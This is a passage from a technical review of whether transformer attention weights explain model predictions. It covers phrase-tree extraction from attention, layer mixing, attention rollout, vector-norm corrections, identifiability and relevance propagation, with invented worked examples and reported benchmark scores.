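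Other work uses the weights as an input to a better explanation. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes their direct use as still debated and combines them with established explanation methods. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note that averaging the weights of a language model's heads is unreliable, so they use ablation results to learn how much each head's weights should count. Their method is about as accurate as methods that need many ablations for every text, and it takes much less computation. Attention weights evidently contain information about what a model used, but the researchers needed separate experiments to learn how to extract it.

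*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) extended the dispute to models that generate text. Dangal and Shakya increased the attention that small language models give to articles, prepositions and punctuation, by 16% to 24% where they measured it. This had no effect on the predictions of two models, seemed to harm a third, and had mixed effects on a fourth that roughly cancelled out. They concluded that these words contribute through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive. However, they confirmed the increase only for words five positions back, and some of the tests that found no effect involved words 40 to 90 positions back.

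Changing the text did have an effect. Distance hurt the models' predictions less when Dangal and Shakya inserted commas at approximate clause boundaries than when they inserted them at regular intervals. This hints that the models are sensitive to where clauses end, and the evidence came from altering the input, not from reading a heat map.

### What readers make of the maps

To test the plausibility of their modified network's attention weights, Mohankumar and colleagues showed 15 computer science graduates pairs of heat maps, one from that network and one from an ordinary network. The graduates judged the modified network's map to be the better explanation for 72% of Yelp reviews. This preference doesn't show whether either map was useful to them.

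*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study. A transformer helped them by displaying its predicted category and probability. For some articles, it also highlighted words in the abstract according to their attention weights. The experts rated the probability above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, but their average ratings for the highlighted words were mostly between 1.6 and 2.6.

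Experts preferred highlighting with coloured backgrounds or darker text to bars under the words, although bar length is easier to judge precisely. They reported less mental effort with coloured backgrounds than with plain text (37 against 46 out of 100), but found plain text the least frustrating. Carvallo and colleagues think this may be because the experts were used to plain text.

Five people in one field are a small sample. The weights were also averaged over all the heads in the final layer, a kind of average that Cohen-Wang and colleagues call unreliable, and the ratings might have been higher with better weights. But the ratings varied with colour and shape even though the weights were computed the same way, so how convincing a heat map looks depends partly on graphic design.

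## Phrase trees extracted from transformer attention

Guo did not compare the AGT's selected runs with the treebank's trees, but other researchers have made this comparison for transformers, using whole test sets and trivial trees as baselines. In *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020) extracted a complete phrase tree for each sentence from a transformer's attention weights, without further training.

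The study used BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, each in a base version with 12 layers of 12 heads and a larger one with 24 layers of 16. All four are language models pre-trained to predict words in large amounts of unlabelled text. They date from 2018 and 2019 and are very small by current standards.

### Splitting a sentence where attention changes

An attention head gives each word a row of weights showing how that word's attention is divided among the words of the sentence. In pictures of these rows, Kim and colleagues noticed blocks of neighbouring words with similar rows. Many blocks matched constituents, such as "the price of plastics". They therefore assumed that neighbouring words with similar rows belong to the same constituent.

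The difference between two neighbouring words' rows is their syntactic distance. Earlier parsers had learned such distances in training, whereas Kim and colleagues calculated them directly from the attention weights. One of their measures is the Hellinger distance. For rows $p$ and $q$, it is

$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_k \sqrt{p_k\, q_k}}$$

The distance is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows with no overlap. The method splits the sentence at the largest distance, then splits each part at its own largest distance, and continues until only single words remain.

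Here are invented weights for "the dog chased a cat". Each row shows how one word divides its attention:

| | the | dog | chased | a | cat | Distance to next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| chased | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| a | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| cat | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.81 | |

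The largest distance, 0.69, is between "dog" and "chased", so the first split separates "the dog" from "chased a cat". Within "chased a cat", the larger distance is 0.35, after "chased", so the second split leaves "a cat" as a group. The result is ((the dog) (chased (a cat))), which is the correct tree.

A heat map with one shade per word would not show this tree. Averaged over the five rows, "cat" receives 0.42 of the attention, "dog" 0.28, and no other word more than 0.14, so the map would emphasise two separate nouns. The method finds phrases by comparing how words *give* attention, while Guo looked for them among the words that *receive* it, so even a perfect score for the extracted trees would not justify reading a dark stretch in a heat map as a phrase. The method can't be applied to the AGT because each of its layers has only one set of weights, not a row for every word.

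### Scores against trivial trees

The main test used the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* sentences with hand-drawn trees. Kim and colleagues calculated F1 for each sentence and averaged the results. For each model, they used a separate set of sentences with known trees to choose the best-performing layer, head (or average of a layer's heads) and distance measure, so the method needs some trees even though it needs no training. They also tried distances between hidden vectors, for a total of 348 combinations for a base model.

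| Source of the trees | F1 | F1 with added bias | Best layer without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 18.1 | | |
| Untrained XLNet-base, attention | 20.1 | | |
| Right-branching trees | 39.4 | | |
| BERT-base | 32.4 | 42.3 | 9 of 12 |
| BERT-large | 34.2 | 44.4 | 17 of 24 |
| GPT-2 | 37.1 | 41.3 | 9 of 12 |
| GPT-2 medium | 39.4 | 42.3 | 10 of 24 |
| RoBERTa-base | 33.8 | 42.1 | 9 of 12 |
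| RoBERTa-large | 34.1 | 42.3 | 14 of 24 |
| XLNet-base | 40.1 | 48.3 | 9 of 12 |
| XLNet-large | 38.1 | 46.7 | 11 of 24 |

The untrained XLNet has the same design as the pre-trained model but random parameters. Its trees are hardly better than random ones, so the method does not produce phrases by itself. Pre-training adds at least 12 points. Attention gave better trees than hidden vectors for every model except XLNet-large without the bias.

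The right-branching trees are much harder to beat, and only XLNet-base does so without the bias, by 0.7 points. In the example above, the right-branching tree contains "dog chased a cat", "chased a cat" and "a cat". Two of these three groups are correct.

XLNet-base reaches a similar score but recovers different kinds of phrases. It finds 56% of noun phrases, compared with 24% for the right-branching trees, and 68% of adverb phrases, compared with 38%. But it finds only 26% of verb phrases (against 71%) and 35% of subordinate clauses (against 68%). It usually misses the longer units that Guo expected higher layers to compose. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method is good at finding small chunks. They also noticed that words such as "ago", "too" and "far" have rows unlike their neighbours', which may help the method find adjective and adverb phrases.

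### What the added bias does

English sentences tend to branch to the right, so Kim and colleagues also tried adding a bias in that direction. With $n$ words there are $m = n-1$ distances, and each becomes

$$\hat d_i = d_i + \lambda\,\bar d\left(1-\frac{i-1}{m-1}\right)$$

where $\bar d$ is the sentence's average distance and $\lambda$ is 1.5. The first distance gets the largest addition and the last gets none, which favours early splits. In the example, the distances rise from 0.20, 0.69, 0.35 and 0.17 to 0.73, 1.04, 0.52 and 0.17, and the tree stays the same.

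If every word attends only to itself, no two rows overlap, so all four distances are 1. With the bias they become 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, and the method splits off one word at a time from the left, which produces the right-branching tree. A head with no information about phrases therefore scores about 39.4, not about 20.

With the right-branching bias, BERT-base rises from 32.4 to 42.3, but the bias alone would give 39.4, so the model's attention adds about 3 points. Across the eight models, attention adds between 2 and 9 points to the score from the bias alone. Kim and colleagues added the bias partly to test whether the models' attention already reflected the right-branching shape of English. If it did, the bias should have made little difference, but it helped a lot, mainly with verb phrases and subordinate clauses.

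On a second dataset, MNLI, right-branching trees scored 51.9, and every model without the bias scored lower, between 36.1 and 49.1. With the bias, the best model scored only 3 points higher than the right-branching trees. Kim and colleagues point out that MNLI sentences are shorter and have no punctuation, which helps trivial trees, and that a parser produced the reference trees.

### Attention after training on labels

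Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, applied the same method to networks trained to classify text, which is closer to Guo's setting. Luo fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on labelled examples from four tasks. QQP and STS-B involve judging whether two sentences have the same meaning, while QNLI and MNLI involve judging whether one sentence supports another.

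Luo scored each of a model's 144 heads separately and always added the bias. These are the highest scores for some of the models:

| Model | F1 | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Subordinate clauses | Adverb phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching trees | 39.46 | 24.9% | 71.8% | 68.8% | 38.1% |
| BERT | 39.47 | 46.5% | 68.8% | 67.3% | 65.0% |
| BERT, tuned on QQP | 39.97 | 45.4% | 68.8% | 67.3% | 61.5% |
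| BERT, tuned on QNLI | 39.74 | 51.0% | 68.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa | 39.60 | 47.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| RoBERTa, tuned on QQP | 39.41 | 43.0% | 69.5% | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| RoBERTa, tuned on QNLI | 43.95 | 52.5% | 69.5% | 66.8% | 69.2% |

The best of BERT's 144 heads beats the right-branching trees by 0.01 points. A head with no phrase information would do about as well because of the right-branching bias, and some of the top heads may be of that kind. The best recall for subordinate clauses is 67.32% in BERT and in all four fine-tuned versions of it, as would be expected if the same nearly right-branching head had the best recall each time and fine-tuning hardly changed it.

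The noun-phrase result is more impressive, but the 46.5% should also be read with caution. Luo chose the best head separately for each phrase type, so no single head achieves all the scores in a row of the table. Luo also reports the maximum over 144 heads on the test sentences, which inflates the figure. A fair baseline would be the best of 144 heads in an untrained BERT with the same bias, which Luo did not include.

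Still, attention in these models contains information about short phrases. Selection probably doesn't explain a lead of more than 20 points on a test set with thousands of noun phrases. Kim and colleagues chose their settings on separate sentences, used no bias for their main results, and recovered between 38% and 56% of noun phrases.

Training on labels contributed little to these scores. Fine-tuning hardly affected the lower layers' average scores. In the upper layers, the inference tasks raised the average and the similarity tasks lowered it. These changes are hard to interpret because no head in the original BERT beats the right-branching trees by more than 0.01 points. If a head's distances became more even, its trees would become more right-branching and its score would usually rise. The only sizeable gain in the best score is RoBERTa's 4.35 points on QNLI, and Luo does not report how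 much scores vary between training runs.

### Switching heads off

Luo also tested whether the heads with better trees contribute more to the classifiers' accuracy. In every layer, Luo ranked the 12 heads by their F1 before fine-tuning, then switched off the best or worst few and measured accuracy on QQP and MNLI.

In BERT, switching off the best heads lowered accuracy more than switching off the worst. With the seven worst heads of each layer switched off, accuracy on QQP stayed above 80%, more than 10 points higher than with the seven best switched off. In RoBERTa, however, switching off up to six of the worst heads per layer lowered QQP accuracy faster than switching off the best. The same was true on MNLI for one or two heads per layer, but beyond that, switching off the best heads lowered accuracy more.

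Switching off heads is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence of use than a match with trees, but it doesn't isolate phrases. With the bias, a head whose words all attend to themselves or to the next word ranks near the top in BERT. Switching off such heads could hurt performance because the network loses information about word order.

Limisiewicz and Mareček describe a related experiment on a translation model by Voita and colleagues, who looked for attention heads that match dependency relations, which link pairs of words such as a verb and its subject. When the researchers removed 75% of the encoder's heads while trying to preserve its performance, the share of heads matching these relations rose from 17% to 40%, and translation quality hardly changed. These heads seem useful for translation, although linking a verb to its subject is not the same as treating a phrase as a unit.

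### Balustrades in translation encoders

Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, had already extracted phrase trees in a different way. They trained transformers to translate between English, French and German, and inspected the 96 heads of each encoder. In about two thirds of the heads, they found stretches of neighbouring words that all had most of their attention weight on the same word. Each stretch forms a vertical bar in a plot of the weights, and they called these bars balusters because a series of them looks like a balustrade.

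A baluster often covers a phrase, such as a noun with its determiner, or a clause between two commas. The word that receives the attention may be outside the phrase's core. In longer balusters, it is often a punctuation mark or a conjunction. A heat map of received attention could therefore highlight a comma instead of the words in the clause.

Their algorithm first keeps only the largest weight in each word's row. Each baluster then counts as a candidate phrase, weighted by its average attention, and the algorithm adds the weights when several heads have a baluster over the same phrase. If two heads have a baluster over "the dog", with averages of 0.9 and 0.7, that candidate gets 1.6. Because short balusters are more common, the algorithm rescales the weights so that candidates of every length have the same average. Finally, it searches for the tree with the best score. It uses all 96 heads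 and has no settings tuned to known trees.

| Source language | Extracted trees, F1 | Best baseline | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.6 and 32.8 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| German | 42.6 and 43.6 | 34.8 | 29.3 |
| French | 41.9 and 44.2 | 31.3 | 25.3 |

Each language has two scores, one for each of the other two languages its encoders were trained to translate into. All the scores are clearly higher than those of untrained encoders, but the best baseline here is a right-aligned balanced tree, not the right-branching tree. Mareček and Rosa note that their English reference trees are strongly right-branching, so the English result would probably look worse against a right-branching baseline.

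Their scoring is also more lenient than exact matching, since a group counts as correct if it doesn't cross the boundary of any phrase in the reference tree. The F1 scores are therefore not comparable with those of Kim and colleagues. Some errors are serious. In one extracted tree, the subject "their plants" and its predicate "have been damaged" join only at the root.

Using 100 parsed sentences to select only the most useful heads raised F1 by 3 to 10 points. Mareček and Rosa think this gain partly reflects overtuning and avoid strong conclusions.

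### Choosing heads without known trees

Li, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, objected to using annotated trees to choose attention heads. These trees are expensive to produce, and many languages have none. Researchers who select heads by their match with a treebank may also overlook heads that group words sensibly but differently than its annotators did.

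Li and colleagues ranked heads by how well each one's attention rows fit some tree, whatever that tree is. A head ranks high if words within a group have similar rows and the two halves of a group have different ones. Both conditions are necessary. With only the first, a head in which every word has the same row would rank highest. But when they added the second, a head in which every word attends to itself or a neighbour ranked highest, so they also gave longer groups more weight.

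Li and colleagues then combined the trees from the top-ranked heads. Without any bias towards right-branching trees, the F1 scores on the Penn Treebank were 37.1 for BERT-base, 42.1 for RoBERTa-base and 42.7 for XLNet-base. Three of the six BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet models beat the right-branching trees. The two GPT-2 models scored 27.2 and 29.1. They think their ranking works badly for GPT-2 because each word in that model can attend only to itself and earlier words.

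Using the ranking to select heads raised the average across the eight models only slightly, from 35.1 with all heads combined to 36.9. An earlier version of the parser, which used known trees to choose the heads, averaged 43.3.

The most convincing results are for other languages. Li and colleagues ranked the heads of multilingual models on plain English sentences and used the same heads for eight more languages. These are the F1 scores for one such model, XLM-R:

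| Language | Right-branching trees | Best trivial trees | XLM-R attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.4 | 39.4 | 45.5 |
| Basque | 22.4 | 24.4 | 38.2 |
| French | 1.3 | 12.9 | 34.0 |
| German | 3.0 | 15.2 | 35.5 |
| Hebrew | 0.0 | 18.1 | 36.7 |
| Hungarian | 0.0 | 14.0 | 33.5 |
| Korean | 21.1 | 21.1 | 45.2 |
| Polish | 0.7 | 28.7 | 39.4 |
| Swedish | 1.7 | 13.3 | 29.9 |

Outside English, trees extracted from attention score 11 to 24 points higher than the best trivial trees. The near-zero scores for right-branching trees probably result partly from annotation as well as grammar. Every group in a right-branching tree extends to the last item of the sentence, so if a treebank attaches the final full stop directly to the top of the tree, every group except the whole sentence is wrong. But the attention trees also outscore balanced and left-branching trees, which don't have this problem.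 An untrained multilingual model would have been another useful baseline.

### Do phrases get longer in higher layers?

None of these researchers measured whether the phrases in attention become longer from layer to layer, which is the first part of Guo's claim. The methods of Kim, Luo and Li can't show this directly, because they always produce a complete tree. For a 20-word sentence, they produce 19 nested groups, including the whole sentence, whether the head is in layer 1 or layer 12. A suitable test would count separately the short and long constituents that the trees recover at each layer, and subtract the numbers that the trivial trees recover.

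The closest evidence comes from Mareček and Rosa. In their translation encoders, layer 1 mostly contained short balusters and heads whose words attend to themselves or a neighbour, while the last two layers had many balusters of varied lengths. This partly fits Guo's description, but "varied" does not mean steadily longer, and they inspected heat maps rather than counting balusters. The share of heads they selected for building trees doesn't change steadily from layer to layer either. On average, 36% came from layer 1, 3% from layer 2, 10% each from layers 3 and 4, and about 20% each from layers 5 and 6.

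The layers that produce the most accurate trees vary by model and dataset. On the Penn Treebank, Kim and colleagues got their best results mostly from middle layers. GPT-2's scores tended to fall with depth, while the other models' scores tended to rise. On MNLI, five of the eight models did best in one of their first three layers. Luo found higher average scores in BERT's upper layers and RoBERTa's middle layers.

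Research on dependency relations gives some support to the idea of growing spans. Limisiewicz and Mareček report that in GPT-2, attention in lower layers matches relations such as determiner to noun, while attention in upper layers matches subjects more. Determiners are usually close to their nouns, but subjects can be far from their verbs. Evidence from hidden vectors is mixed. *Derivational Probing* (2025) finds that in BERT, small phrases emerge in lower layers and the main structure of the clause emerges higher up, but in GPT-2 both emerge at about the same depth.

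### Tests on newer models

Most of what researchers know about grammar in transformers still comes from BERT and its relatives. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers published up to July 2025. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. The studies often locate grammatical information in the middle layers, but 81% of the methods are purely observational. Graichen and colleagues warn that finding such information in a model does not show that the model uses it. Researchers have done very little work on negation, which was central to Guo's examples.

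Work on current models has mostly turned to dependency relations. *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths* (Sashida, Kojima and colleagues) compares attention heads in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B with chains of two or three dependency links, and finds that the heads both overlap and specialise. *An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extracts whole dependency trees from attention scores without extra training, but neither study recovers constituents.

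*Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) divides Chinese and English sentences into 13 components and measures how much attention each receives at every layer. Attention to the components changes across layers in very similar ways in the two languages. But because the researchers marked the components beforehand, the measurements can't show that the model itself groups the words this way.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) is more informative about whether models use such structure. It replaced the output of single heads while models were translating, and measured the effect on the grammatical structure of the translation. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, one head in a middle layer had most of the influence, while in mGPT the influence was more spread out. A head's output depends on the vectors it averages as well as on its attention weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the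 weights.

Applying the syntactic-distance method to a current model would also require some care with attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention from most words in almost any text. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) reports that some middle heads in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 reflect the structure of graphs described in text, but that the sink heavily dilutes the pattern.

A sink that takes the same share of attention from every word shrinks all Hellinger distances by the same factor, so the tree doesn't change. If the sink takes 90% in the dog-and-cat example, the largest distance falls from 0.69 to 0.22. Unequal shares can change the tree. Two neighbouring words with 90% and 50% of their attention on the sink are 0.32 apart even if they divide the rest identically, and the method would split the sentence between them.

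Developers of parsers that learn without known trees have largely moved from attention weights to other signals. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026) lists several recent methods based on pre-trained models. One applies learned versions of linguists' tests for constituents, another measures how a model's hidden vectors change when the context does, and a third looks for word sequences that recur when a language model paraphrases a sentence. None of these methods uses attention weights, and the 2025 and 2026 studies described here do not extract phrase trees from the attention of any current large language model.

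## What a weight means after many layers of mixing

Methods that extract trees from attention treat each row of weights as describing how one word relates to the others. This is accurate at a transformer's first layer. At layer 8, a weight on position 5 applies to the vector that the seven earlier layers produced there, which blends the fifth word with others. A transformer mixes information between words at every layer, whereas a recurrent encoder does so once, before a single attention layer.

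Guo's network, the AGT, does not have this problem, because all its layers weight the original word vectors. The problem arises when people read a transformer's heat maps layer by layer, as Guo read the AGT's.

### Two layers and three words

Suppose a transformer with two layers and one head per layer classifies "not very good" using only the final vector at position 3. In these invented weights, each row shows how one position divides its attention:

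| | Position 1 (not) | Position 2 (very) | Position 3 (good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from position 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, from position 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, from position 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, from position 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A heat map of layer 2 would shade "very", because position 2 gets 0.8 of the attention. But layer 1 filled position 2 mostly with "not". If the value vectors are plain copies of their inputs, the share of "not" in the final vector is

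$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

and "very" contributes only 0.11.

Real transformers also have a residual connection, which adds each position's old vector to the output of the attention step. Position 3 therefore keeps some of "good" however little attention it gives to itself. The result depends on how much the old vector counts:

| Calculation | not | very | good |
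|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights at layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Traced through both layers, no residual connection | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Traced, old vector counts for 50% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Traced, old vector counts for 80% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

The top word changes from "very" to "not" to "good", although the attention weights are the same throughout.

### How much BERT mixes

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split each position's new vector in BERT-base into a part from other positions and a part from its own old vector, then compared their lengths. Other positions supplied 19% on average. The estimate would be 97% from raw attention weights, and 49% assuming an equal split between attention and the residual connection. The last row of the table is therefore the most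 realistic for a typical position, though individual positions ranged from 1% to 61%.

The mixing still adds up over BERT's 12 layers. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how strongly each input word influences each vector inside the model. A position's own word accounted for a median of 30.6% of that influence after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

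A share of 30.6% after one layer can be consistent with the finding that a layer mostly preserves its input, because the two studies measure different things. Kobayashi and colleagues add up the vectors from other positions before measuring the length, so vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. Brunner and colleagues measure each word's influence separately and then add the sizes, so dozens of small influences can make a large total.

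Labeling a deep position with its original word has some basis. In the last two layers, that word was still the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions. A learned linear transformation could also match 93% of the last layer's vectors to the right word in the text. But a vector may contain much other information even when its original word can be recovered.

Brunner and colleagues also found that the closest neighbours contributed more in early layers than in later ones, while words more than ten positions away contributed most in deep layers. This fits the idea that deeper layers handle longer stretches of text, but it is weak evidence about phrases because the researchers measured distance, not grammar.

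### Attention rollout

The best-known correction traces weights back to the input words, as in the example. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, called it attention rollout. They average the heads at each layer to get one matrix $A_l$, average that with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results:

$$\hat A_l = 0.5\,A_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R_l = \hat A_l\, R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

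Row 3 of $R_2$ in the example is the 0.26, 0.28 and 0.46 in the table.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, given a beginning such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder, measured the change in the probability of the right answer, and calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights:

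| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Raw weights did well only at layer 1, where each position still contains information only from its own word. This is expected if mixing is the main problem. Rollout recovered most of the lost performance at the deeper layers.

The improvement from rollout nearly disappeared on a sentiment classifier. For a small version of BERT trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the correlation with input gradients at the last layer was 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema used only 100 sentences, and gradients are not a perfect standard, but neither correlation supports treating the attention maps as explanations.

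Rollout assumes that a share of attention is a share of information, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) takes rollout's output to describe propagation through attention, not how the network's vectors change. The equal split is far from the 19% that Kobayashi and colleagues measured. Rollout also produces the same map whichever class the network predicts, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes of image classifiers.

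The most serious omission for composition is the feed-forward layers, which transform each position's vector separately after the attention step. Attention can bring "not" and "good" together at one position, but any non-linear combining of the two happens mainly in the feed-forward layer that follows.

### The size of the vectors

A weight can also mislead within a single layer. An attention head multiplies each weight by a transformed vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the product:

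$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $f$ combines the value transformation with the head's output matrix. If the transformed vectors for "not", "very" and "good" have lengths of 4, 0.5 and 6, the layer 2 weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become contributions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, so "good" contributes the most even though "very" has the largest weight.

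The correction considerably changes how much different items appear to contribute in BERT. BERT's heads give a lot of attention to commas, full stops and the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that their vectors tend to be short when the weights are large, so these items usually contribute little. The correction also lowers the estimated contribution of common words. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. A heat map of raw weights would therefore leave out much of the distinction between function words and content words, on which Guo's examples mostly depended.

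A vector's length does not indicate its direction, so two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector may have no bearing on the class that the network predicts. The method also relates each vector only to positions in the previous layer, unless someone traces the results further down. The 2021 version adds the residual connection and layer normalisation (a step that rescales each vector) but leaves out the feed-forward layers. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the approach to those layers.

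### Different weights with identical output

In a long text, some of what a heat map shows has no effect on the attention head's output. Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if one can work them out uniquely from that output, and they proved that the weights are not identifiable when the text has more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions.

The argument is a matter of counting. A head in BERT-base has value vectors of 64 numbers, so the transformed vectors $t_j = f(x_j)$ vary in at most 64 independent directions. Changing the weights by amounts $\delta_j$ leaves the output alone if

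$$\sum_j \delta_j\, t_j = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

These are at most 65 independent conditions. A text of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 128 weights, so the weights can change in at least 63 independent directions and still meet the conditions. Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough change leaves them all positive.

Jain and Wallace's replacement weights only had to preserve the classifier's final output. Brunner and colleagues' alternative weights preserve the head's whole output vector, so the change doesn't affect any later part of the network. But their proof does not guarantee that the alternative weights differ much from the originals, and it usually doesn't apply to texts of 64 tokens or fewer. Most sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank are much shorter than that.

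Their remedy, effective attention, subtracts the part of the weights that cannot affect the head's output. Subtracting it removed the peak of attention on the separator in BERT's middle layers, which agrees with the finding about short vectors. Effective weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares of a total.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof starts from finished weights and ignores how the head computes them from queries and keys. When that step is included, identifiability depends heavily on the length of the key vectors. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar complaint about replacement weights that a trained network might never produce.

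### Relevance propagation

Instead of following attention up from the words, relevance propagation starts with the score for one class and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer. The aim is to conserve the total, so that the words' relevances add up to the score. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, use this rule for an attention head:

$$\mathcal R(x_j) = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_{ij}\, x_j}{\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, x_k}\; \mathcal R(y_i)$$

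The rule applies separately to each number in the vectors. It divides the relevance $\mathcal R(y_i)$ of each output $y_i$ among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In the restaurant review used to explain erasure, each sentence's relevance would be its weight multiplied by its lean.

Relevance depends on the value vectors and the residual connection as well as the attention weights. Unlike the weights, it is specific to a class and can be negative. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes an earlier method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that has similar aims and also passes relevance back through attention and residual connections.

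But Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, so a word gets credit only for the content it supplies, not for changing where other positions attend. If "not" affected a prediction only by drawing attention away from "good", their rule would give it no relevance for that effect. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations, including that of Ali and colleagues, also lacked proper rules for the feed-forward blocks.

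A later method, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to the weights and half to the values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this equal split is flawed because the result depends on the order of multiplication. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 and 3 first, the factors get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6, even though the function is the same. In both cases, setting any one factor to zero changes the output by 24.

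### Comparing the corrections on film reviews

Ali et al. tested their method on transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. They started with a text of placeholders and restored the real words in the method's order of importance. A good ranking quickly raises the probability of the correct class, and they measured this by the area under the probability curve. You et al. hid one token at a time from BERT and correlated the change in its output with each method's scores.

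| Method | Restoring words, treebank | Restoring words, IMDB | Correlation with hiding, treebank | Correlation with hiding, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | | |
| Last layer's attention | 0.712 | 0.708 | | |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | | |
| Relevance, weights held constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Relevance, AttnLRP | | | 0.22 | 0.25 |

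On the treebank, rollout is barely better than the last layer's raw weights. Methods that trace the class score back through the network do much better. Ali and colleagues designed the best-performing method, but You and colleagues, who had no part in designing it, also found that its scores came closest to matching the effect of hiding words.

Even so, a correlation of 0.26 on the longer IMDB reviews is low. The results also depend on the test. When You and colleagues removed words cumulatively from treebank sentences, AttnLRP did slightly better than the method that holds weights constant. Text full of placeholders or gaps is also unlike ordinary training data, so part of the measured effect may come from the strange input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind depends on assumptions, and that researchers should publish those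 assumptions with the heat map.

A position's attention weight can differ greatly from its effect on the output, as an example from number theory shows. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to sort elliptic curves, a kind of equation, into two classes using 128 numbers per curve. He then copied the internal vector at one position from a curve of one class to a curve of the other and measured how much the output changed. Position 31 had the largest effect but received under 1% of the attention in the head examined. Position 11 received 10% but was not among the ten most influential positions. Attention did match the general pattern of influence, since it was higher at prime-numbered positions and most of the influential positions were prime.

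### Shapley values and learned maps

Recent work adds other information to the weights. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the value of a group of other words, over all possible groups. Calculating this exactly would require running the network on every subset of the text, so the study uses less computation by defining a group's value from attention weights multiplied by their positive gradients.

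The simplest version counts only attention from the classification marker, an extra item at the start of the text whose final vector goes to the classifier. These figures are the average drop in the network's output for the predicted class after masking the top-ranked words:

| Method | Treebank | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the marker | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
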